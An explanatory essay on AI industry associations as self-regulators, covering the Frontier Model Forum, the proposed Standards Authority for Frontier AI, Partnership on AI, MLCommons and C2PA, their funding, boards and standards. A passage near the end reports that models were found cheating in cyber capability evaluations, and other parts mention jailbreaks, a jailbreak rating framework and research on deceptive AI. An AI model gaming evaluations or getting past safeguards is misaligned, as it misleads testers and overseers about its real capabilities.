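# AI industry associations as self-regulators: what they do, and how to tell a working body from an announced one

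## What makes an industry association a regulator

An industry association is an organisation that acts jointly for its members, which are companies in one industry. The members fund it, usually through annual fees, and their representatives usually sit on its board. Most associations lobby governments, run conferences and training, and publish guidance. Some also write rules for their members, and a smaller number check whether members follow the rules and penalise those that don't. AI companies have been forming associations since 2016, and several of these now work on safety. Outsiders can't easily tell how far any of them regulates its members, because a mission statement reads much the same whether or not anyone enforces it.

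A regulator is usually a government agency, but it doesn't have to be. *Decentring Regulation* (Black, 2001) reviews the many academic uses of the word "regulation" and proposes that it is a sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others, according to defined standards, with some broad outcome in view. An association of companies can attempt this, but its position is odd because the "others" are companies that also sit on its board and pay its staff.

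### Four things that people confuse

"Industry self-regulation" is a loose label. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on which ways of governing AI are feasible once a model is in use, applies it to the Frontier Model Forum (an association of large AI developers), individual companies' own safety policies, the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, and the voluntary use of risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The grouping suits the paper's purpose because nobody can legally compel any of these. It is less useful for working out who oversees whom, since only the Forum is an organisation with members.

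A lobby group argues for or against laws on its members' behalf and asks little of the members themselves. An association can lobby and also do other work, sometimes through a body with some independence. The trade association for US cosmetics makers, for example, pays for a panel that reviews the safety of cosmetic ingredients. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), an OECD study of consumer-protection schemes, describes the panel as independent of the association, although the association's president chairs the committee that sets the panel's general direction.

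A technical standards organisation writes specifications for how to build, measure or label something. Anyone may adopt them, and the organisation mostly leaves it to buyers, certifiers and governments to require them. In the United States, for example, the Toy Industry Association developed the world's first toy safety standard in 1976, according to the OECD. It later became a formal standard of ASTM International, a standards organisation, where a committee of industry representatives, consumer groups, doctors, child-development experts and officials revises it by consensus. The standard was voluntary until 2012, when the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made it mandatory under federal rules.

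A self-regulatory body is an organisation through which an industry sets rules for its own members, checks compliance and acts on breaches. FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokerage firms, is the example AI companies cite most. Such bodies vary considerably in how involved the state is. Black distinguished four cases: a government may require an industry to regulate itself, approve rules the industry has written, threaten to pass a law unless the industry acts, or play no part at all. Co-regulation usually means that an industry body regulates its members under powers and supervision provided by law.

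A voluntary pledge to a government involves no association. Each company makes a promise, and the government has to follow it up. One example is the White House Accord, a statement on internal controls, outside auditors and board review that six AI companies signed with the US president on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, government officials met the companies to set dates for some of the promised steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

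### One rule and the three functions

The OECD study lists three jobs that a self-regulating industry may do alone or share with government: developing the rules, monitoring compliance and ensuring enforcement. These jobs make very different demands on an association. Suppose its members agree to test all frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before release.

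The association would first have to turn that sentence into a rule that a company could break, starting with which models it covers. The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either common benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The bar therefore rises as newer models reach 12 months of wide use. The association would also have to decide whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff, which tests to require, who may run them, and what result should hold a model back. It would need a procedure for settling these questions among competitors, some of whom will have a model nearly ready to release.

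Vague texts are much easier to agree on than precise ones. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, and executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. One principle is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That sentence alone is not enough to determine whether a company has broken the principle. It was not meant for that use, since, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the guidelines do not aim to shape a future regulatory system.

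An association needs access to its members' records or models to check compliance. When a member reports that it tested a new model, the association has to find out whether it did and whether the tests were any good. It could read the company's records, send in an external auditor (an outside organisation that checks a company's safety practices against a stated standard), or rerun the tests itself. Rerunning the tests takes specialist staff, a lot of computing power, and a copy of the model or a secure connection to it before release. The association also has to notice any model that a member never submitted.

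The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) already asks applicants for something close to this. Its *Membership* criteria require an applicant to provide evidence that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these assessments may lead it to delay or suspend a deployment. This evidence shows that the company has a process, but not whether it followed that process for a recent release.

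Companies may not follow their industry's rules if nobody checks closely. British payday lenders adopted standards for their short-term, high-cost loans in 2012, but when a government department surveyed customers in May and June 2013, it found that lenders were not fully complying. The OECD study records this as a failure to self-regulate.

If a member releases an untested model anyway, the association needs a penalty it can impose, such as a fine, publicity or expulsion. Members have to accept that power in advance, probably by contract. Someone has to judge the case, and a panel of the company's direct rivals will not look fair to the company or to anyone else. The penalty also has to be worse for the company than the delay it avoided by skipping the tests.

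Some older schemes rely on the state for enforcement. The National Advertising Division, which reviews advertising claims in the United States, refers advertisers that ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission. In financial services, a government can make membership of a scheme a condition of an operating licence and revoke the licence of a firm that defies the scheme. Without such backing, an association's harshest penalty is expulsion, which frees the company from its rules. *Beyond Training* identifies this as the structural limit of self-regulation, since an association can bind its members but not a developer that never joined or someone who modifies an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

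### Announced, established, operating

News reports tend to describe a new body as if it already exists when someone has only mentioned it. Three words help distinguish the stages of setting one up.

The founders of an announced body have stated a plan for it, but the body does not yet have legal existence, staff or output. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, is an example. Its founders had not set out its enforcement powers when The Next Web covered the plan in September (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*, 2026). An established body legally exists and has a charter, money and staff, whether or not it has done anything with them. An operating body carries out a stated function.

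Calling an industry association "operating" tells a reader little without saying what it does. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is established, with an executive director, a board of member representatives and income from member fees, and it operates as an information exchange. According to the FMF's *FMF Information Sharing*, its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in their models (such as ways round the safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The FMF's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance safety research, and to help information flow. None of them covers checking whether a member follows the practices or penalising one that doesn't, so it would be misleading to describe the FMF as an operating regulator.

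*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, draws the same distinction by comparison with INPO, the US nuclear power industry's self-regulator. It describes the FMF as a possible early form of such a body, but one that "has a very long way to go". The FMF may still be useful as an information exchange, just as ASTM has been useful to toy buyers without policing toy makers.

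### The main AI associations

Six organisations come up most often in discussions of self-regulation in AI, and they are not all the same kind of thing.

- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association in the strict sense. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues, though Frontier Model Forum states that it does no lobbying.
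- Partnership on AI began as a project of five technology companies, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as Fortune (2016) reported at its launch. It now brings together academic, civil-society, industry and media organisations to write recommendations, and Partnership on AI describes itself as "not a trade group or advocacy organization"; its tax category, 501(c)(3), is the one for charities.
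- MLCommons is an engineering consortium of companies and academics that builds shared benchmarks, including tests of how fast computers train AI models and of how often chatbots give hazardous answers. It is closest to a technical standards organisation, and it has also joined Partnership on AI as a partner.
- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a technical standards organisation. It publishes an open specification for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to a picture, video or sound file.
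- The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under OASIS Open, an existing standards organisation. Its member companies write guidance and share tools for protecting AI systems from attack.
- China's AI Industry Alliance combines an industry association with an instrument of state policy. Chinese ministries backed its creation in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry provides its secretariat.

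Large companies belong to several of these at once. Membership is much better evidence of what a company is willing to discuss with its competitors than of what anyone could make it do.

### The case for and the case against

One argument for letting the industry lead is that the people who best understand a new model work for the company that built it, and only that company has the model before release. An association can arrange access by contract, without waiting for a law. It may also be able to pay for better testing. Industry insiders doubt that the Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, has the expertise and funding for the most complex systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has argued that industry should provide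 most of the money for a new testing body, so that it can hire first-rate people and afford the computing power, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The OECD study also concluded that industry schemes adapt more easily than law and may matter most in new fields where technology moves fast. Its evidence is skewed in favour of such schemes, though, because most of its 23 case studies had no independent evaluation and they leave out areas where self-regulation had not worked.

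However, the companies that would write the testing rule and pay the testers have a conflict of interest, because they lose money when a test delays a product. The OECD study lists several ways this can go wrong: members weaken a rule until everyone can sign it, the body's staff grow too close to the firms they watch, or a few large members shape the scheme to suit themselves and keep newcomers out. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 cites an unnamed person who worked with the FMF, who says that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about a risk by creating a new institution,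 which may not solve the problem. Black noted that the Australian and British governments' guides to regulation, from around 2000, suggested not using self-regulation where public interest is high or the activity is especially risky. The FMF says its main concern is chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

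## How a self-governance body is formed

Companies can announce a self-regulatory body in an afternoon, but setting one up takes months of ordinary work. Founders don't always follow the steps below in order, and they often take several at once.

1. Somebody proposes the body and describes its job. A proposal can die here because rivals think it mainly suits the company that wrote it, or because it depends on a government that loses interest.
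2. The founders agree to go ahead. As competitors they need legal advice on what they may discuss with one another, and they may disagree about how much control over their own products to give up.
3. They register a legal entity. In the United States this is usually simple: a state incorporates the body, which then claims a category of tax exemption. A business league, or 501(c)(6), serves the common interests of its members. A charity, or 501(c)(3), has to serve the public, and donors can deduct what they give it. Registration is more likely to stall when the founders also want legal powers for the body, since they then have to wait for a law or an executive order.
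4. They write a charter, which settles who votes and what the body can demand of its members. Penalties are the hardest part to agree on, because any founder may one day have to pay them.
5. They find the money. A small office costs a large company almost nothing, but testing frontier models is expensive, and the founders may argue over whether the biggest should pay most and whether paying more should buy more votes.
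6. They appoint a board and a chief executive. Good candidates want to know the budget and the powers before they accept, and the founders may not have settled either.
7. The chief executive hires staff. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model already work for the companies that the body would oversee.
8. The body sets admission rules. If they are strict, it looks like a closed club. If they are loose, companies with no frontier model get a say in the rules for companies that have one.
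9. The body starts its first work programme. Founders have good reason to begin with something they already agree on, which gets a document published but doesn't show how the body would handle a dispute.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The FMF took all of these steps within about a year. Very little of it existed when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023. According to the launch text, Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders would set up an advisory board over the coming months, and a working group and executive board would lead the work on a charter, governance and funding.

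Two records show what happened next: the dated list of news and reports on the *Publications* page of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and the FMF's first tax return, for July 2023 to June 2024. American non-profits' tax returns are public, and the website Siviq republishes this one.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2023 | The four founders announce the FMF, which they incorporate in Delaware the same year |
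| 24 October 2023 | First issue brief, on red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) |
| 25 October 2023 | The founders name Chris Meserole as executive director |
| 8 February 2024 | The FMF joins the US AI Safety Institute's consortium |
| March 2024 | The FMF hires its first employee besides the director |
| 1 April 2024 | The AI Safety Fund starts its first round of grants |
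| 20 May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join |
| 31 July 2024 | Briefs on security practices and on safety evaluations |
| 28 March 2025 | The FMF announces its information-sharing agreement |
| 22 April 2025 | First of a series of technical reports |

The first brief came out a day before the founders named Chris Meserole director and about five months before he had any staff, so people at the member companies presumably did much of the work. Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank where he had run a programme on AI and emerging technology, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*.

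The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has had a modest budget. In its first year it took in $2,001,096, of which $2 million was membership dues, and spent $1,026,420. About a fifth of the spending went on legal fees, which fits the FMF's account that it spent the year developing its governing documents and policies. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the following year.

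Both totals work out to $500,000 per member, counting the four founders in the first year and all six companies in the second. Neither document contains a fee schedule, so equal fees are an inference. If that inference is right, the fee is negligible for each member, but the FMF would lose a sixth of its income if one left. Three million dollars a year is enough to run expert meetings and write reports, but it would cover little of the cost of testing every frontier model before release.

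Each voting member appoints one director. The first return lists five directors. Four came from the companies and each gave the FMF an average of one hour a week, and the fifth was Meserole. The later annual report lists six board members, one per company. Four hold policy or public-affairs posts, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services. People in these jobs can agree to a joint paper, but most would probably have to consult colleagues before promising that their company would hold back a model.

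The Frontier Model Forum's founders planned an outside advisory board, but the plan seems to have lapsed. In a 2024 version of its "about" page, the Forum still promised a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society. The current page mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives. Nothing forced the founders to keep the promise, and no outsider had a vote to oppose the change.

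The FMF wrote its admission criteria in its first year, so the founders never had to apply. A new member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the FMF still had the same six members two years later, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The FMF deliberately defined frontier models to include more than the current state of the art, so that more companies could contribute. The short membership list must therefore have some other cause, such as a lack of interest or the requirement for a safety record.

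The FMF's policy against lobbying is unusual for a business league. On its first tax return, the FMF ticked the box for organisations that spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying, all of it in-house, which is consistent with the policy. The FMF can still try to influence government in other ways. It has sent comments to the US standards agency NIST and responded to the government's call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In the June 2026 hearing, Meserole promised not to advocate specific policy measures, but he then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. This is mild advocacy, and the member companies have their own lobbyists who can press for stronger measures.

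The first return records a conflict-of-interest policy, but no whistleblower policy and no independent audit of the accounts. These gaps hardly matter in an office with one or two employees, but they would matter a good deal in a body that held confidential evidence about its members' safety failures.

The FMF has kept publishing, and its recent work includes a method for rating jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safeguards) by how much they would help a cyber attacker. The method is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. Executives from five of the six members, all but Meta, praise it in the FMF's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Meta's absence may mean nothing, but an association that works by consent depends on its least willing member, and Meta's chief executive has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

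### The AI Safety Fund

When the founders named Meserole in October 2023, they and several philanthropic partners also committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. The partners were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Frontier Model Forum now describes the fund as a $12 million initiative.

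The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. In the second, in November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients and added cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million, but Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million. The FMF also funds some researchers directly, which may explain the difference.

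At least some of this money has produced tests that developers can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, with original photographs and micrographs, about problems that come up in laboratory work on viruses. A model that answers them well could help someone carry out dangerous experiments. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the time of the annual report, it had not released them because the prompts themselves might be dangerous and had to be reviewed first.

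The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund at first, which kept the AI companies somewhat removed from the choice of researchers. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the FMF took over. An association whose board consists of AI companies' employees now manages money for research into those companies' products. The projects described in the annual report don't look chosen to favour the companies, since a high score on a virology test is bad news for the developer. But a researcher whose next grant depends on the FMF has reason to be careful about criticising its members, whether or not anyone at the FMF would hold it against them. Going by the published figures, little money is left, and the FMF plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

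### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

SAFA has a proposal, and its three founders broadly agree and have begun looking for a chief executive. Most of the steps between that agreement and the search are undecided or unknown.

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a standards body led by the United States. The body would write tests of whether frontier models deceive people and of their abilities in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and would update the tests every quarter. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review 30 days before general release, and the review could become mandatory once the body had worked out a formal procedure. Hassabis had already discussed the idea with the White House,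 European officials and rival laboratories, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

Hassabis modeled his proposed body on FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would have supplied most of the hardware and staff, as well as the money. The board would have included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

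Google, OpenAI and Anthropic formed a working group that met several times from July onwards, most recently in the second week of September, according to 經濟通's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). At first the companies wanted federal oversight, and the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, which then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration, while 李 attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since an administration that was already divided would have been easy for Zuckerberg and Huang to influence.

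李 reported that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly welcomed a federal framework but argued that the leading laboratories had to set up a standards body even if the government didn't support one.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Hassabis endorsed the essay and pointed to his own earlier proposal. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on that proposal, The Straits Times reported. At the time, President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes", which made early federal backing unlikely.

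On 24 September, The Information published *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which gave the group's tentative name and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The three companies were going ahead without government oversight. Most of what is publicly known about SAFA's design comes from this article and its unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated the report, and The Next Web noted that it had not independently verified it.

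The second-hand accounts differ slightly on how far the search for leaders had got. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, about becoming chief executive, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李's account put both on a longer list of candidates, with the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg, and said the companies had not yet formally approached everyone on it. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's AI testing centre. Judging by these names, the founders seem to want people whom both parties in Washington and AI safety researchers would take seriously, but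 the lists don't show that anyone has accepted a job.

The working group had a clearer idea of what SAFA would do. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out what companies must do to keep safety promises they have already made. Most of this work is writing rules. Although testing had been the main point of the proposal in July, the group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the government's Centre for AI Standards and Innovation.

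Membership was also undecided. SAFA would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to fall under the first evaluations, although they could later if their models became capable enough. If the founders leave Meta out, a major developer is exempt from the rules, but if they set a threshold that covers Meta, three of its competitors will have decided that its models need inspecting, which will draw antitrust scrutiny.

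The three companies plan to start a new body even though all of them already belong to the FMF. According to 李, they want one that has more power to act and can take a direct part in testing and evaluation. The FMF's board may be another reason, though none of the companies has said so. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appoint three of its six company directors. Meta appoints one, and would presumably resist turning the FMF into a regulator. In a new body, the three can write the charter before anyone else has a vote.

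As of early December 2026, SAFA has been announced, but a report that it has already launched is unconfirmed. Hassabis, who wrote the plan for it, gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. The National reported that he plans to spend more time on policy, but he no longer runs the teams whose models SAFA would cover. The timetable looks tight, because the FMF needed three months to name a director and about eight to hire its first employee, even though it had no plans to test or audit anybody. If SAFA does launch by early 2027, it may well have a name, a charter and a chief executive for some months before it can do any of the work described in September.

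### How money and votes shape independence

An industry-funded body can still be independent. That depends more on whether a company that dislikes a decision can stop paying, replace the director, or outvote everyone else. FINRA's members fund it, but they can't simply leave and keep selling securities to the public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule FINRA.

The companies that pay the FMF's fees also appoint its directors, and any of these companies can resign. The FMF's tax return lists four of its five voting board members as "independent", which for the US tax authority broadly means that they take no pay from the organisation and do no significant business with it. The four company appointees meet this definition even though each works for a company that funds the FMF. The fifth member, Meserole, does not meet it because the FMF pays his salary. The arrangement is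 reasonable for exchanging information, since the companies own the information and have to trust whoever handles it, but it would be a poor one for judging whether a member had broken a rule.

Hassabis proposed that industry fund the body and outsiders hold the board's votes. Companies could still put pressure on such a board if they renewed its budget every year or chose its members. Government supervision would have partly addressed this, but SAFA's founders have since dropped it. That makes SAFA's board more important than it was in July, and the reports from September don't indicate who would appoint it. Christiano's place on the list shows how hard it is to find people who know the field and have no ties to it. He is a leading researcher on AI safety and a director of the foundation connected to one of the companies that SAFA would oversee.

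The Partnership on AI gave outsiders a formal share of power from the beginning. Its founding companies promised in 2016 that the board would have equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors, so the companies could not form a majority on their own. The first outside directors included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), by contrast, can act without the agreement of anyone outside the industry.

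Despite the mixed board, Access Now, an international digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its resignation letter, the group complained that civil society's role there had shrunk, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society groups systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because some of its members sold such technology.

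When it resigned, Access Now complained mostly about the companies' conduct, which a balanced board could not have fixed. The directors controlled the Partnership's staff, budget and publications, but the companies had never agreed to let it decide anything about their products, so outsiders had no say over those products even with half the votes. One resignation is weak evidence about an organisation with many members, and Access Now was a campaigning group with a firm position of its own.

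## Writing shared standards

Once an association has a board and some money, it can start writing shared standards for its members. The companies usually have their own practices already, so most of the work is comparing these and finding wording that everyone can accept.

A working group usually writes the shared standards. Each member sends a specialist or two, who explain how their company does a particular job, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Someone then writes a draft that keeps what the companies have in common and is vaguer where they differ. If one company tests after every doubling of computing power and another tests every three months, the draft may just recommend regular testing. The specialists show the draft to their colleagues, who object to anything that would cause their company trouble, and the group revises it.

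Members have to agree that the text is finished. They can approve it by vote, which lets a set share of them overrule the rest, or by consensus, which usually means that nobody objects strongly enough to block it. Consensus gives a stubborn member a lot of influence. After publication, the association may collect comments and issue new versions. To adopt the standard, each company has to change its own procedures, and a company can vote for the text without ever doing so.

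The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is going through part of this process in public with its framework for rating jailbreaks. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover, and the scores combine into a tier. Security experts from the member companies worked on version 1.0, and the FMF asked for public comments after publishing it. It will review the comments "in consultation with our members", so outsiders can advise but not decide. By contrast, consumer groups and doctors have seats on the ASTM committee for toy safety. The FMF also plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which would matter a great deal for any rule based on the ratings, such as a deadline for fixing the worst jailbreaks.

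### Descriptions, recommendations and requirements

An association's text can contain three kinds of sentence:

- A description reports what companies do: "Developers usually test a model for biological risks before release."
- A recommendation gives advice: "Developers should test a model for biological risks before release."
- A requirement sets a condition that a company can fail: "A member shall run the agreed virology test on the final version of a model at least 20 days before release, and send the association the results."

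Standards writers often use "should" for advice and "shall" for obligations. The phrase "best practice" blurs this distinction because it can mean either what the most careful companies do or what every company ought to do.

One FMF text shows how easily the first two kinds mix. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) says its July 2024 security brief was meant to provide a baseline understanding of how firms currently approach the subject, which is description. But the brief itself, *Foundational Security Practices*, argues that companies must combine ordinary software security with practices tailored to frontier AI, which is advice. A company could cite the brief as evidence that it does what its rivals do or that it does what experts recommend, and these are different claims.

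### What the FMF has published

The Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to its own list. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. None of the 23 titles contains the word "standard" or "requirement".

The largest group is about safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks usually include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published a brief on the components of these frameworks in November 2024 and one on thresholds in February 2025. The five technical reports, published from April 2025 to February 2026, cover capability assessments, risk categories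 and thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessments, and advanced cyber risks in more detail. The FMF invited outside organisations to get in touch if they wanted to help refine and harmonise the frameworks.

The FMF's work on biology started with a classification of safety evaluations in December 2024. In 2025 it published briefs on tiers for reporting the results, thresholds and ways to prevent misuse, and in July 2026 it published one on AI agents that use biological software. Most of its work on cyber risks came later, though a brief for security professionals who want to use AI for defence came out in November 2024. The report on managing advanced cyber risks followed in February 2026. Another July 2026 brief covers testing models in several languages for cyber risks and for help with weapons of mass destruction.

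These texts are voluntary but useful. They give six competitors some common terms for evaluations and thresholds, which a government writing a rule can borrow. But an outsider can't use a classification of tests to find out whether Google or Meta ran any of them.

### Treating one report as a rule

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the first technical report in the Frontier Model Forum's series, covers the most important step in a safety framework, the capability assessment. This is a procedure for finding out whether a model has abilities that could endanger the public, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out advanced cyberattacks, or acting autonomously in some advanced ways. The Forum describes the report as a snapshot of emerging practice across the field rather than an account of any one company's methods, so strictly speaking a company can't violate it.

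Even if the FMF's members promised to follow the report, a reluctant company could easily satisfy four of the practices it describes. The table shows how, and its last column lists what a rule would have to specify before anyone could break it.

| Practice | Cheap way to satisfy it | What a rule would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Developers identify and analyse threats, usually with outside experts | Hold one short meeting with one consultant | Which threats, what expertise, and what written record |
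| Evaluations vary in cost and in the strength of their evidence | Give the model a multiple-choice quiz | Which evaluations, on which version of the model, with how much computing power |
| Developers choose methods partly according to their resources | Plead a tight budget or a tight schedule | A minimum for every member |
| Developers also consider the model's expected capabilities and use | Predict a weak model and test it lightly | Who makes the prediction, and what result triggers fuller testing |

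A company that chose the least demanding option every time could truthfully announce that it had assessed its model in line with industry practice. Its staff would know how limited the assessment was, but outsiders would see only the results it chose to publish. Outside researchers could run some tests after release, but by then the model would be in use, and its safeguards might prevent the tests from showing what it could do without them.

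Technical details that sound minor can change the result of an assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Two companies could therefore run the same test on equally capable models, with different computing limits, and disagree about whether either model had crossed a threshold. In July the institute also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read through what a model did as well as look at its score.

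The Frontier Model Forum has a fair reason for not writing strict rules early. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) pointed out that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature. A compulsory test can lock in a bad method, and companies may keep using it because it protects them from blame. But this is mainly a reason not to make a particular test compulsory. Members could still agree to publish which version of the model they tested, how much computing power they allowed it and when they finished. Companies could then keep their own methods, and outsiders would notice if a company left any of this out.

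The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes another partial remedy, in which an outside assessor examines a developer's safety claims using methods different from the developer's own. How much this helps depends on the assessor's access, which is a matter for auditing rules.

### Two technical standards

MLCommons and C2PA have written standards that a product can fail, or at least do badly on. Their subject was easier because people outside the company can examine what the standards cover.

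AILuminate is the MLCommons benchmark for chatbot safety. The paper *AILuminate*, on the benchmark's first full version, lists 12 categories of hazard. Five concern crime or weapons: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. The other seven are hate, defamation, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or the law. Testers give a chatbot many prompts, and AI models trained for the purpose judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written guidelines. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, for each hazard and overall. The grade depends on the percentage of answers that break the guidelines, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

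Version 1.0 came with 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private for the official test, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Keeping these private makes it harder for a developer to train its chatbot on the test prompts. The benchmark has since expanded to include tests in French and Chinese and tests of resistance to jailbreaks. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives a total of 59,624 prompts and 109 models tested.

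MLCommons publishes the grades of the systems it has tested in English and French. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. A buyer who looked only at the ordinary-use grade would overrate the model, especially if the buyer expected attacks.

Even in ordinary use, a good grade indicates only that a chatbot is about as safe as a set of reference models, or safer, and those models may share a weakness. Version 1.0 also tests only one prompt and one answer at a time, so MLCommons left out hazards that emerge over a longer exchange, such as bias. The benchmark doesn't cover most of the FMF's main worries either, since an attacker who wants help breaking into a network will probably use an agent that works for hours. A company can still release a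 chatbot that gets a bad grade, although a hospital or a bank could require a minimum grade in its contracts.

The C2PA standard for pictures, video and sound defines a Content Credential, which is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The camera or editing program that creates the record adds hashes, short codes calculated from the file and from the record. C2PA explains that if anyone later alters either one, the codes no longer match, and software that checks credentials can detect the change. A valid credential doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, since a photographer can stage a scene and sign the photograph.

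C2PA began a conformance programme in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the programmes that certify Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. Applicants sign a legal agreement, send in diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from the programme's staff, according to the Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The staff add accepted products to a public list. C2PA also keeps a list of the authorities whose signing certificates it trusts. It froze the interim version of this list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under that version while the certificate was valid still count as valid under the old rules, so C2PA could tighten the system without making old photographs look fake.

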